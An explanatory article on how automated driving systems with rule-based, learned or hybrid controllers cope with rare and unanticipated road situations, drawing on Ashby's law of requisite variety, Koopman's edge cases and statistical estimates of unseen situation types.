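# How rule-based and learned driving systems handle rare and unanticipated situations

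## What counts as a rare or unanticipated driving situation?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver watching the road. Its most visible use is the robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. A robotaxi usually encounters routine situations, with lanes, signals and other cars that mostly follow the rules. The other situations are hard to list, but they include a worker flipping a hand-held sign, a street closed for a foot race and a load sliding off a truck. The vehicle has to respond acceptably to each one. The controller, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's actions, may use rules that engineers wrote, a model trained on driving data, or a mixture of the two. These designs fail in different ways in unusual situations.

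SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises, even if software steers and brakes. At Level 3 the system drives but may ask a human to take over, at Level 4 it needs no human to take over within stated conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere a person could. The division between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that up to Level 2 the human driver is responsible for whatever the designers failed to foresee. At higher levels, the vehicle has to handle those situations.

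### Who operates driverless vehicles

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the largest American operator. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo served 15 markets and earlier in the year had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) cites regulator's data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week.

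Tesla's scale is harder to determine. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced tracker that showed more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in early December. The Texas register alone listed 1,507 on November 17, compared with 1,321 for Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The tracker's count may be lower because registered cars do not necessarily carry riders. Tesla also claims 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. Waymo had passed 200 million by August.

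Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu (2026) reported that the service covered 30 cities in October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide and Momenta compete with these two companies, while Zoox and Motional compete with Waymo and Tesla in the United States.

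### From sensors to steering

Suppose a person stands at the kerb beside a parked van. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into objects with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian", and places them in an internal model of the surroundings. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software sets a path and a speed, perhaps slowing the car and moving it left. Control software converts that path and speed into steering, braking and throttle commands.

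Sensing and prediction are both uncertain. Marko and colleagues note that combining several sensors improves accuracy but cannot guarantee that the vehicle detects every object at every moment. Prediction has to rely on statistics because most people and vehicles do not broadcast their intentions. It also has to account for how the vehicle affects others. If the vehicle swerves left, it takes away someone else's room, and that person then does something new.

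Engineers can use written rules or trained models at almost any of these stages. Perception relies heavily on trained models because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. For prediction, engineers can train a model on past traffic or write worst-case limits for how hard another car might brake or turn. For planning, they can write rules and cost functions (formulas that score each candidate path, with penalties for things like passing too close to a cyclist) or train a model to produce the path.

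A controller's name depends on how it chooses actions. A rule-based controller uses rules, cost functions or models that engineers wrote, even if a neural network (a trained model) handles perception. A learned controller chooses actions with a model trained on driving data or in simulation, and it is end-to-end if a single trained model turns sensor data into a driving path. Tesla uses an end-to-end network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times. In a hybrid controller, learned parts and written rules both shape the action. In one version, which Marko and colleagues consider promising, a learned component drives while a supervisor monitors for violations of safety requirements and switches to a fail-safe mode when it detects one.

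### The stated domain and the open road

An ADS below Level 5 does not have to drive everywhere. Its designers state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend it to drive, such as roads, weather, speeds and times. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, places the ODD inside a larger set, the operational domain, which includes all the surroundings that vehicles move through.

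In a simple example, two attributes describe the surroundings. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent. The operational domain is every combination of values, formally the product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ of the sets of values, which here gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The ODD specification is a list of statements joined by "and". "Motorway" and "no pedestrians" together leave one of the six combinations, and Shakeri adds a top speed of 60 km/h. Monitoring the ODD means checking whether the current sensor values make the whole specification true. The number of combinations grows quickly with realistic detail, and twenty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a million.

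A vehicle can monitor only what it can measure, and some vehicles cannot detect smoke, for example. Specifications also omit some attributes. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an omitted attribute may take any value, so a specification that doesn't mention smoke permits driving in it. A car can therefore be within its specified ODD in a situation that nobody anticipated.

Operators and regulators can narrow a domain after service has begun. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that Waymo suspended commercial freeway trips in all its markets in November 2026, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

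A longer specification helps, but it can't cover every situation. Marko and colleagues argue that anything physically possible can happen on a road, so any division of the world into relevant and irrelevant conditions is bound to be wrong somewhere. Engineers still need the division, because without it they have no finite specification to build to. The toy ODD above excludes pedestrians, but a pedestrian can still walk onto a motorway, and the car has to do something sensible in the seconds before it can stop or leave. Road environments also change, as when e-scooters arrived and when many pedestrians began wearing face masks in 2020. An open context is an environment like this, which changes over time and whose relevant conditions nobody can fully list in advance.

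Testers work with scenarios, each of which describes a road, the road users, and what each user does over some seconds or minutes. They cannot run every combination, so they pick typical ones. Marko and colleagues use the term "unknown scenarios" for those that can happen in reality but that nobody has tested the vehicle on.

### Rare and unanticipated are different things

A driving situation is rare if it occurs infrequently per mile driven. It is unanticipated if a particular system's rules, training data and tests did not cover it. A situation can be either one without the other, but people often call both "edge cases", which causes a good deal of confusion.

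| | The designers provided for it | The designers did not provide for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common on the road** | A red traffic light | A person in a yellow raincoat, for a system trained only in fair weather; in part, a stopped school bus |
| **Rare on the road** | A broken traffic signal that the developers have simulated | A pedestrian carrying a disco ball |

The disco ball example comes from Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, who described it to Tech Brew as a sight that no developer expects. The raincoat example resembles a real case that the safety engineer Phil Koopman recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, in which an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction zones.

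Stopped school buses fit the table awkwardly. They are common and developers certainly knew about them, but Waymo's cars still handled them badly. Knowing about school buses in general doesn't mean providing for each state a bus can be in, with its stop sign extended or folded back and children nearby or not, so the bus belongs only partly in the right-hand column.

Neither the rarity of a situation nor whether engineers anticipated it determines whether the vehicle copes. Olson thinks general-purpose vision algorithms do fairly well with things like the disco ball. The car only needs to detect a person on foot and leave room. A vehicle can still mishandle a signal failure on the street after engineers have rehearsed it in simulation. Coping is measured by coverage, which is the share of situations, weighted by frequency or risk, in which a controller acts acceptably.

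How rare a situation is also depends on whether you consider one driver or a whole fleet. Most human drivers never encounter something that happens once in a million miles, but Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 200 times in the 200 million miles they had driven by August 2026.

### Koopman's edge cases, and what corresponds to them in written rules

Tech Brew does not count the trouble with school buses as an edge case, because school buses are relatively common. Koopman, by contrast, defines an edge case in his 2026 essay as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however often people encounter it on the road. By his definition, heavy parkas in summer are edge cases, and so are high-visibility vests if the developers collected their data away from construction sites.

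Koopman pictures training data as clusters of points, one for dry roads and one for wet. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, and the model has nothing to extrapolate from. Other events, such as spilled oil making a dry road slick, belong to ordinary driving but are too rare to appear in the sample. Koopman compares these to lottery jackpots, which someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see, even though the jackpot is the outcome that matters most. Such events form a heavy tail, in which each is very unlikely but together they carry too much risk to ignore.

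The novelty may be a new object, such as a stop sign Koopman has seen with instructions to yield to crossing jet fighters. It may be a new attribute of a familiar object, as with the yellow raincoat. Or every element may be familiar and only the combination new. For example, a person may be standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". New combinations are the hardest to cover by collecting data because there are so many. A hundred familiar elements yield 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and most of those have no special meaning for driving, so a developer cannot tell in advance which ones to look for.

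By Koopman's definition, an automated vehicle has met an edge case whenever it makes a mistake without an equipment defect. This is a sensible way to assign work, since someone should then check the training data. But calling the situation an edge case doesn't explain the mistake, because no failure could count as evidence against that explanation. Koopman also reports that retraining does not always fix a fault. When more examples don't help, a shortage of examples was probably not the only cause.

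The definition also presupposes training data, which a hand-written planner does not have. For such a planner, the equivalent is a gap in what the engineers wrote. Marko and colleagues observe that designers fix the structure of the vehicle's internal world model at design time, and that nobody can guarantee it includes every property and relation the vehicle will need. Koopman's kinds of novelty apply fairly well to these gaps. A new object is one for which the model has no class. A new attribute is one for which it has no field. If the model records "stop sign" but has no field for "held by a person", no downstream rule can use the difference. A new combination is one that no rule addresses, or one in which two sound rules conflict. An engineer can in principle find a missing field by reading the specification, but whether training data contain enough examples of something is a matter of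 degree, which the developer has to measure or discover on the road.

### Three ways of failing

The driving chain gives a way to sort failures that works for every kind of controller.

The vehicle may not perceive the relevant feature at all, as with the early system that had trouble detecting people in yellow clothing. A perfect planner would not have helped, because it would have planned for an empty road.

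The vehicle can also perceive the feature but misinterpret its meaning. For example, a car might correctly identify the worker's hand-held stop sign and halt, but then drive off as it would at any junction, treating an order to stay stopped as an order to stop briefly. Olson told Tech Brew that cases that depend on human behaviour and require reasoning are trickier than purely perceptual ones like the disco ball.

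In the remaining case, the vehicle interprets the scene correctly but has no adequate action. If a broken-down truck fills the lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line that the planner may never cross, the car can represent all of this correctly and still be stuck. Koopman notes that a remote assistant, a person who advises the vehicle from a distance, may also lack the authority to resolve a problem if company policy forbids moving the vehicle remotely.

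Investigators need evidence from inside the system to tell these failures apart, and an end-to-end model may not produce a separate list of objects for them to check. A failure at one link also does not always end in a crash. Koopman describes driving towards a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with what looked like a clear gap between them. He slowed because something about the scene felt wrong, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. He worked out that it was straining against a cable leash, too thin for him to see, that stretched across the gap he would have driven through.

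## What does the law of requisite variety say about a vehicle controller?

Coverage describes how well a controller does across the situations it meets, but the responses it has limit how well it could do. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worked out such a limit and named it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is his term for the number of distinguishable states something has, or the logarithm of that number.

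Ashby's law of requisite variety has a condition that ordinary driving constantly breaks, but many people know the law only in a loose form that omits it. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014), for example, states that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. Taken literally, that would make safe driving seem impossible, because a road has far more states than a car has manoeuvres.

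### Ashby's table

Ashby describes a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator, or controller). D picks a row in a table that both can see, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives the outcome. R wins if the outcome is acceptable. On the road, the row might be "a ball rolls out from between parked cars" and the column might be "brake". The table stands for everything R has to take as given, such as the grip of the tyres.

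Ashby adds the condition that no column may contain the same outcome twice, because no general result follows if the table can contain anything. A controller that always picks the same column then gets a different outcome for every disturbance. To get the same outcome for another disturbance, it has to switch columns. With n columns, one for each response, it can get the same outcome for at most n disturbances. So d disturbances must produce at least d/n different outcomes.

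Eight disturbances and two responses leave at least four outcomes, as in this table, where letters stand for outcomes:

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **J** | W |
| 2 | W | **J** |
| 3 | **K** | X |
| 4 | X | **K** |
| 5 | **L** | Y |
| 6 | Y | **L** |
| 7 | **M** | Z |
| 8 | Z | **M** |

Bold type marks one of R's best strategies, which produces J, K, L and M twice each. No strategy can produce fewer than four different outcomes. If only J is acceptable, R can succeed against at most two of the eight disturbances. More generally, a regulator with n responses and g acceptable outcomes can deal with at most n × g disturbances.

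The bound describes the best case, and a particular table can be worse. Ashby prints a table with nine rows and three columns, for which the bound is three outcomes, but the fewest R can achieve is five. Two of the rows contain only outcomes that occur in no other row, so each adds one outcome, and the remaining seven rows need at least three more.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety and two responses have 1 bit, so the outcomes must have at least 2 bits, which is again four outcomes.

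### The entropy form

Counting treats all disturbances alike, but some are much more common than others. Entropy, written H, takes frequency into account. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible states, where p is the probability of each state, and for equally likely states it equals the logarithm of their number. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once you know the disturbance. Ashby's derivation, with E for the outcome, takes four steps:

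1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R.
2. The no-repeats condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). With the response held fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
3. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), and the right-hand side can't exceed H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

If the response is a function of the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the law takes its familiar form, H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

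The extra term, H(R|D), matters for a controller that partly guesses. A car that steered at random would have a high H(R), but its H(R|D) would be equally high, so the two would cancel. The controller can reduce the variety of outcomes by at most H(R) − H(R|D), which is the amount of information its response carries about the disturbance. In Ashby's terms, a regulator is limited by its capacity as a communication channel from disturbance to response. One of his examples is a driver whose windscreen is obscured by rain. The driver's arms and pedals work as well as before, but less information about the road reaches them.

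The law is a fact about the possible arrangements of a rectangular table and, as Ashby also points out, does not depend on experiment. No new sensor or computer will therefore disprove it. For the same reason, it applies only to tables that meet its condition.

### Braking breaks the no-repeats condition

When a car brakes for a pedestrian, a cyclist, a loose dog, a fallen mattress or a red light, it usually stops in time. The "brake" column therefore repeats the same acceptable outcome many times, which violates the condition.

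Ashby extends the law to tables in which an outcome can appear more than once in a column. If it can appear up to k times, the minimum number of outcomes falls from d/n to d/(k × n). With eight disturbances, two responses and k = 4, the minimum is one, so two responses could in principle produce the same good outcome every time. In another of Ashby's tables, one of the four responses gives the desired outcome against four of the five disturbances, so R can use that response every time if the fifth disturbance never occurs.

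The extension also corrects for irrelevant detail in the description of the road. Suppose the description also records whether the car ahead is red. The number of disturbances, d, doubles. But the colour doesn't change the effect of braking, so each outcome appears twice as often in its column, k doubles too, and d/k stays the same. Anyone who compares the variety of the road with the variety of the controller in a safety argument therefore needs to know how many of the road's differences require different responses, because irrelevant detail can make a raw count of road states arbitrarily large.

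Gershenson illustrates the loose form of the law with an industrial robot that fits four types of screw and so has to distinguish at least four situations, or six if two more types are added. This is correct if each type needs its own treatment, but the robot can treat two types as one if they take the same bit and torque.

Some driving tables do meet the original condition. Ashby sets an exercise about a car whose back wheels are skidding. The disturbance is the side to which the tail is moving, and the response is the direction in which the driver turns the wheel. Ordinary driving advice is to steer towards the side to which the tail is sliding, which fills in the table as follows:

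| | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Tail slides left | Car recovers | Skid gets worse |
| Tail slides right | Skid gets worse | Car recovers |

In each column, the two skids lead to different outcomes, so a driver with only one response must get one of the skids wrong. A driver with both responses still has to know which way the tail is sliding to choose the right one.

A controller may still need little variety in its outputs. Another of Ashby's exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, or about 6.3 bits per second in total. Experience shows that this is normally enough, and Ashby asks the reader to infer an upper limit on the disturbances that gusts, traffic and shoals cause. A car needs faster reactions than a ship, but the same reasoning suggests that the variety a driver must counter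 is tiny compared with the variety a camera records.

### The stop sign on a post and the stop sign in a hand

If a few actions are enough for most situations, the harder requirement is to tell apart the situations that need different ones. Koopman's example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign makes a useful test, because the car already has every action it needs:

| | Stop, then go when clear | Stop, and wait for the sign to change |
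|---|---|---|
| Sign on a fixed post | Car proceeds correctly | Car blocks the road indefinitely |
| Sign held by a road worker | Car enters the work zone against orders | Car proceeds correctly |

Now suppose the perception software records the same thing in both cases, say "stop sign, person beside it". Let f map a situation to the controller's internal state, and let g map that state to an action. If f(post) = f(hand), then g(f(post)) = g(f(hand)), so the car does the same thing in both situations and is wrong in one of them. If the car chooses at random, it is right with probability p in one situation and 1 − p in the other, so it is right half the time on average when the two are equally common.

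This argument holds whether g is a list of rules or a neural network. An end-to-end network's internal state may have no label such as "stop sign", but if the numbers that reach its final layers are the same for both scenes, the network outputs the same path. The internal state also includes memory, so it may differ between the scenes if the car saw the worker turn the sign a few seconds earlier.

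Adding actions helps only if one of them is acceptable in both rows. Stopping to ask a remote assistant might qualify. But a car that can't tell the situations apart would have to ask at every stop sign with someone standing beside it, which would delay its passengers and other drivers.

The alternative is to make the internal states differ. Koopman lists several clues: high-visibility clothing, a visible construction zone, whether the pole meets the ground on the roadway or beside it, the type of pole, and a detailed map. None is decisive, because the construction zone may be round a corner, the map may be out of date, and a person in a high-visibility vest may be leaning on an ordinary sign.

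He adds more cases from around schools. A hand-held paddle means "stay stopped" when someone extends it and nothing when it hangs at their side. The stop sign on a school bus works much the same way when it is extended or folded back. A student may also wear a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. With the post and the road worker, this makes seven situations but only three ways to treat the sign: stop and then go, stay stopped, or disregard it.

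A controller therefore needs only three internal states, or about 1.6 bits, to choose correctly among the seven. Extracting even this little information from camera images may be very hard. Ashby's law measures how much information the right answer contains, but not how difficult the answer is to compute, which is much of the engineering problem.

### What a controller can do and what it will do

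Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. In their example, a heater is powerful enough for a blizzard but has been configured never to run at full power, so the room gets cold anyway. They also describe temporal variety. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year won't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater.

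They take Ashby's law to be about effective variety. This is the right reading for vehicles, because they rarely lack intrinsic variety. A car with ordinary steering and brakes can follow a huge number of paths. In the stop-sign case, the car's intrinsic variety includes both correct actions, but once perception has merged the two situations, its effective variety between them is zero. The entropy form of the law can measure this. If the two situations are equally common, the correct controller's response carries one bit of information about which one occurred, while the response of a controller that merges them carries none.

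Engineers who write rules for a controller deliberately reduce its effective variety. A rule that a planner may never cross a solid line excludes many dangerous paths, but also the one safe path around a broken-down truck. Chin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in organisations, where a delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion gains flexibility but also gives them more room to act against its goals. A learned controller can lose effective variety without anyone intending it. If the training data contain no example of a car waiting for a worker to turn a sign, the network may never produce that behaviour, though the vehicle is capable of it.

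### Does a good controller have to be a model of the road?

A later theorem appears to prove that telling situations apart requires an internal model of the world. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system whose events S have fixed probabilities, a regulator with actions R, and a table that gives the outcome Z for each pair of event and action. A regulator is any rule that gives the probability of each action for each event. An optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible.

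The proof starts with an optimal regulator that sometimes answers the same event s with action r₁ and sometimes with r₂, where the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in the direction that makes the outcomes' frequencies more unequal, would lower the entropy of the outcomes. An optimal regulator already minimizes this entropy, so all the actions it uses for s must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a mapping that assigns one action to each event, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

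The proof shows that an optimal regulator never needs to randomise, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede part of this gap, writing that other regulators may do equally well without being models but are "unnecessarily complex".

Their definition of a model also includes regulators that nobody would normally call models. If braking leads to the same outcome in every situation, "always brake" is an optimal regulator and a valid mapping, though it contains no information about the road. The entropy criterion is also odd for driving, because a car that crashed the same way every time would have zero outcome entropy.

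Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of "internal model" is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is no evidence that a good agent needs one. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes a related point. He considers the 1970 claim false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from partial information. The proof shows that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves the same as one that first reconstructs the system's variables and then acts on them, but the two need not work the same way internally. Wentworth offers a modified theorem with conditions under which the regulator must build a model internally.

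For a vehicle, the most serious gap in the 1970 proof is that it lets the regulator's action depend directly on the event s. This in effect assumes that the car has already determined whether the sign is on a post or in a hand, which is the problem perception has to solve.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. They replace the theorem with one in which an agent and its environment change state together in discrete steps, and an observer names a set of good states. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty group of good states that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. For a car following a truck, this group might be the states in which the car is far enough back to stop.

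Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the model these beliefs form may be trivial, and it is as much a part of the observer's interpretation as of the agent. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and they say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

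Work on control and vehicle safety still cites the theorem for more than it proves. Chin and colleagues cite it to claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, apply it to the organisation that develops an automated vehicle, and say its engineers need accurate models of the vehicle and its surroundings. The 1970 proof doesn't establish either claim, though both may be sound engineering advice. It also doesn't settle whether an end-to-end network needs an explicit list of the objects around it.

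### Closing the gap

Ashby's bound shows what a designer can change when a controller falls short. Each of g acceptable outcomes can appear at most k times in each of n columns, so the table has at most n × k × g acceptable cells. To deal with d disturbances, the controller needs at least d of them:

n × k × g ≥ d

With eight disturbances, two responses, one acceptable outcome and no repeats, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8, so the inequality fails. To satisfy it, the designer can enlarge the controller's repertoire from two responses to eight, reduce the disturbances it meets from eight to two, or accept four outcomes instead of one. Combining changes can also satisfy it, for example with four responses and two acceptable outcomes. Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee success, because the acceptable cells may share rows and leave some disturbances with no acceptable response.

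Engineers can enlarge a controller's repertoire by adding manoeuvres or a remote assistant. They can also replace narrow responses with ones that work against more disturbances, which raises k. A new manoeuvre helps only if the controller can recognise when to use it. For example, a car programmed to wait for a worker to turn a sign must also be able to detect the worker.

An operator can reduce the variety a vehicle meets by restricting the ODD, which removes rows from the table. Ashby was more interested in discovering that the variety had always been smaller than it looked, because the parts of a disturbance depend on one another. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have about a million combinations, but all of them can occur only if the attributes vary independently. If ten of the attributes are determined by the other ten, only 1,024 combinations can occur. Ashby calls this dependence a constraint,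 and he considers finding one the only hope for a regulator that can't be expanded and must meet the same standards.

This hope is risky on a public road. An engineer may notice that school buses appear only on weekday mornings and afternoons, and simplify the controller accordingly. But this constraint is only a regularity in past traffic, and in an open context it can break at any time, such as when a school runs an evening trip.

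Ashby calls lowering standards a "somewhat trivial solution, though not to be forgotten", but it matters more than that for vehicles. A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that a vehicle enters when it can't or shouldn't continue. Accepting this outcome adds acceptable cells to many rows at once, though not to every row. Stopping on a quiet street causes a delay, but stopping on a railway crossing makes things worse.

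### Probability, severity and time

Counting states ignores how often each one occurs. Entropy accounts for frequency, but it can give too little weight to rare failures that matter for safety. Suppose one of eight disturbances makes up 93% of all cases and the other seven make up 1% each. The entropy of the disturbances is then about 0.56 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight were equally likely. Under the no-repeats condition, a controller that always makes the same response could handle the common disturbance perfectly and fail in a different way on each of the other seven. Its outcome entropy would still be only about 0.56 bits, which looks close to perfect regulation.

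Neither measure includes severity. If one of those seven failures is a long wait behind a parked van and another kills a pedestrian, both add the same amount to the entropy. Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems, and that a dangerous event is a safety problem even when luck prevents harm.

Ashby pointed out that the same success rate can make a regulator's long-term record good or bad, depending on the stakes. One win from three lottery tickets is a good result overall, but one acquittal from three murder trials is a bad one. He concluded that where every disturbance threatens death, the record is good only if every outcome is good. Developers and government regulators of driverless cars accept some residual risk, so they have to choose a standard between these extremes, and the law of requisite variety doesn't specify what it should be.

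The table also assumes that R finishes responding before the outcome begins to take shape, which Ashby acknowledges is often not the case. Conant and Ashby distinguish a regulator that responds to the cause of a disturbance from one that responds only to the resulting error. In their example, a cow stands in a stream of icy air. Its skin senses the cold, and its body generates heat before its blood has cooled at all. A regulator that waited for the blood to cool could never remove all the variation in its temperature. A car that slows when a ball rolls into the road is likewise responding to a cause, and it has more time than a car that waits for a child to appear after the ball.

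Sometimes the row that D picks contains no acceptable cell. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 5 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop. If there is no room to swerve either, no action the controller takes from that moment will lead to an acceptable outcome. At 20 km/h the same car needs less than 4 metres, so slowing down beside the parked cars before the child appeared would have saved the child.

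## Why does driving more miles not exhaust the rare situations?

Ashby's table lists every disturbance in advance, but the engineers of a driverless car discover many of them by driving. The obvious procedure, which Koopman calls drive/fail/fix, is to drive until the car does something unsafe, fix the cause and carry on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces his position paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, he warns that this procedure may never make a car acceptably safe, because there may be too many kinds of rare and dangerous event on the road. Whether he is right depends on how many kinds there are, which engineers can't infer from a fleet's failure rate.

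### Two fleets with the same failure rate

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cases in which a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. There are 100 kinds of surprise in the first case and 100,000 in the second, and testing covers a billion miles in both. The testers see each of the 100 kinds about ten times, but they see 1% of the 100,000 kinds. Fixing all of the kinds they see in the second case raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

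Two hypothetical fleets, A and B, both start with one surprise per 100,000 miles. Fleet A has 10 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per million miles. Fleet B has 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 10 billion miles. Both fleets drive 10 million miles, and their engineers fix every kind perfectly as soon as they see it.

If a kind of situation occurs at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that it has not appeared after m miles is e^(−λm). In fleet A, λm is 10, so the chance is about 0.00005 for each kind, and the engineers have almost certainly seen all ten. On average, they see the last of the ten for the first time after about 2.9 million miles. In fleet B, λm is 0.001, and 99.9% of the kinds have yet to appear.

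| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Miles per surprise at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | 10 | about 100 |
| Miles per surprise afterwards | almost no surprises left | about 100,100 |

Each fix in fleet B removes a surprise that the fleet would otherwise meet only once every 10 billion miles. After driving 200 million miles, as Waymo has, fleet B would still meet one surprise per 102,000 miles. Cutting its rate of surprises to a tenth would take 23 billion miles.

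Real traffic presumably lies somewhere between the two fleets, with a few common kinds of situation and many rare ones. A Zipf distribution describes this pattern, with the i-th most common kind occurring at a rate proportional to 1/i^β. After m miles, the combined rate of the kinds not yet seen is roughly proportional to m^(−(1−1/β)). If β = 1.25, halving that rate takes 32 times as many miles. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this value of β to reproduce how slowly neural networks improve with more data, so it is an illustration and not a measurement of roads.

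### Estimating what nobody has seen

Fleet B's engineers would notice that the fleet keeps meeting new kinds of situations. They can also estimate the combined rate of all the kinds it has never met by dividing the number of kinds it has met exactly once by the miles driven. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method in their work on German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

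If each kind of surprise occurs independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the expected number of kinds met exactly once in m miles is the sum of λm·e^(−λm) over all kinds. Dividing by m gives the sum of λ·e^(−λm), which is each kind's rate multiplied by the chance that it is still unseen. This sum is the expected rate per mile of meeting kinds not seen before. The result holds for any set of rates, so engineers don't need to know how the rates are distributed.

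In fleet B, about 100 kinds of situation have appeared exactly once in 10 million miles, which gives an estimate of one situation of a previously unseen kind per 100,000 miles. The true rate is one per 100,100 miles. In fleet A, each kind has appeared about ten times, so almost certainly none has appeared exactly once.

The engineers have to keep logging a situation after they have fixed it. If they log only failures and every fix works perfectly, each kind of situation appears in the log exactly once, and fleet A would seem to have one unseen surprise per million miles when it has almost none.

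A count of zero doesn't rule out a small tail of rare situations. Suppose fleet A also faced a vast number of extremely rare kinds of situations, with a combined rate of one surprise per 3.3 million miles. It would meet about three of them on average in 10 million miles, but would have a 5% chance of meeting none. Ruling out a smaller tail takes more miles, which is also part of why proving a low crash rate takes so many.

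Estimating how many kinds remain unseen is much harder than estimating how often they will occur. *STADS* (2018), a paper that treats software testing as a search for new species, describes estimators by the statistician Anne Chao that give a lower bound on the total number of kinds. A common version adds f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) to the number of kinds seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. For fleet B, with f₁ = 100 and f₂ = 0, the bound is 5,050 kinds, while the true total is 100,000.

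Engineers can also count only the kinds of situations that matter, such as those that could injure someone. A controller that learns from examples may need to encounter a situation more than once, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times.

### What counts as one kind?

This reasoning assumes that future miles resemble past ones and that sightings are independent. A power cut breaks the second assumption, because thirty cars can encounter the same dead traffic signals in one evening. The thirty log entries make the situation look familiar, but they all come from one event and should be counted as one sighting.

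The method also needs an agreed way of sorting events into kinds, and an engineer can get almost any answer by changing how they are sorted. If every event is its own kind, every kind has appeared exactly once, and the fleet's experience seems to be no help with future events. If every event is classed as "road user does something odd", then from the second event onward no kind has appeared exactly once, and the tail of rare situations seems to disappear. A sensible rule is to count two events as the same kind if one fix deals with both. Applying this rule means testing the fix on the second event, which takes more work than comparing descriptions.

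*Blind-Spot Mass* notes that researchers have less often connected such estimates with the risk of deploying a machine-learning system. The nearest studies of driving data use a related tool, the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many packets of random football stickers someone must buy to collect every player.

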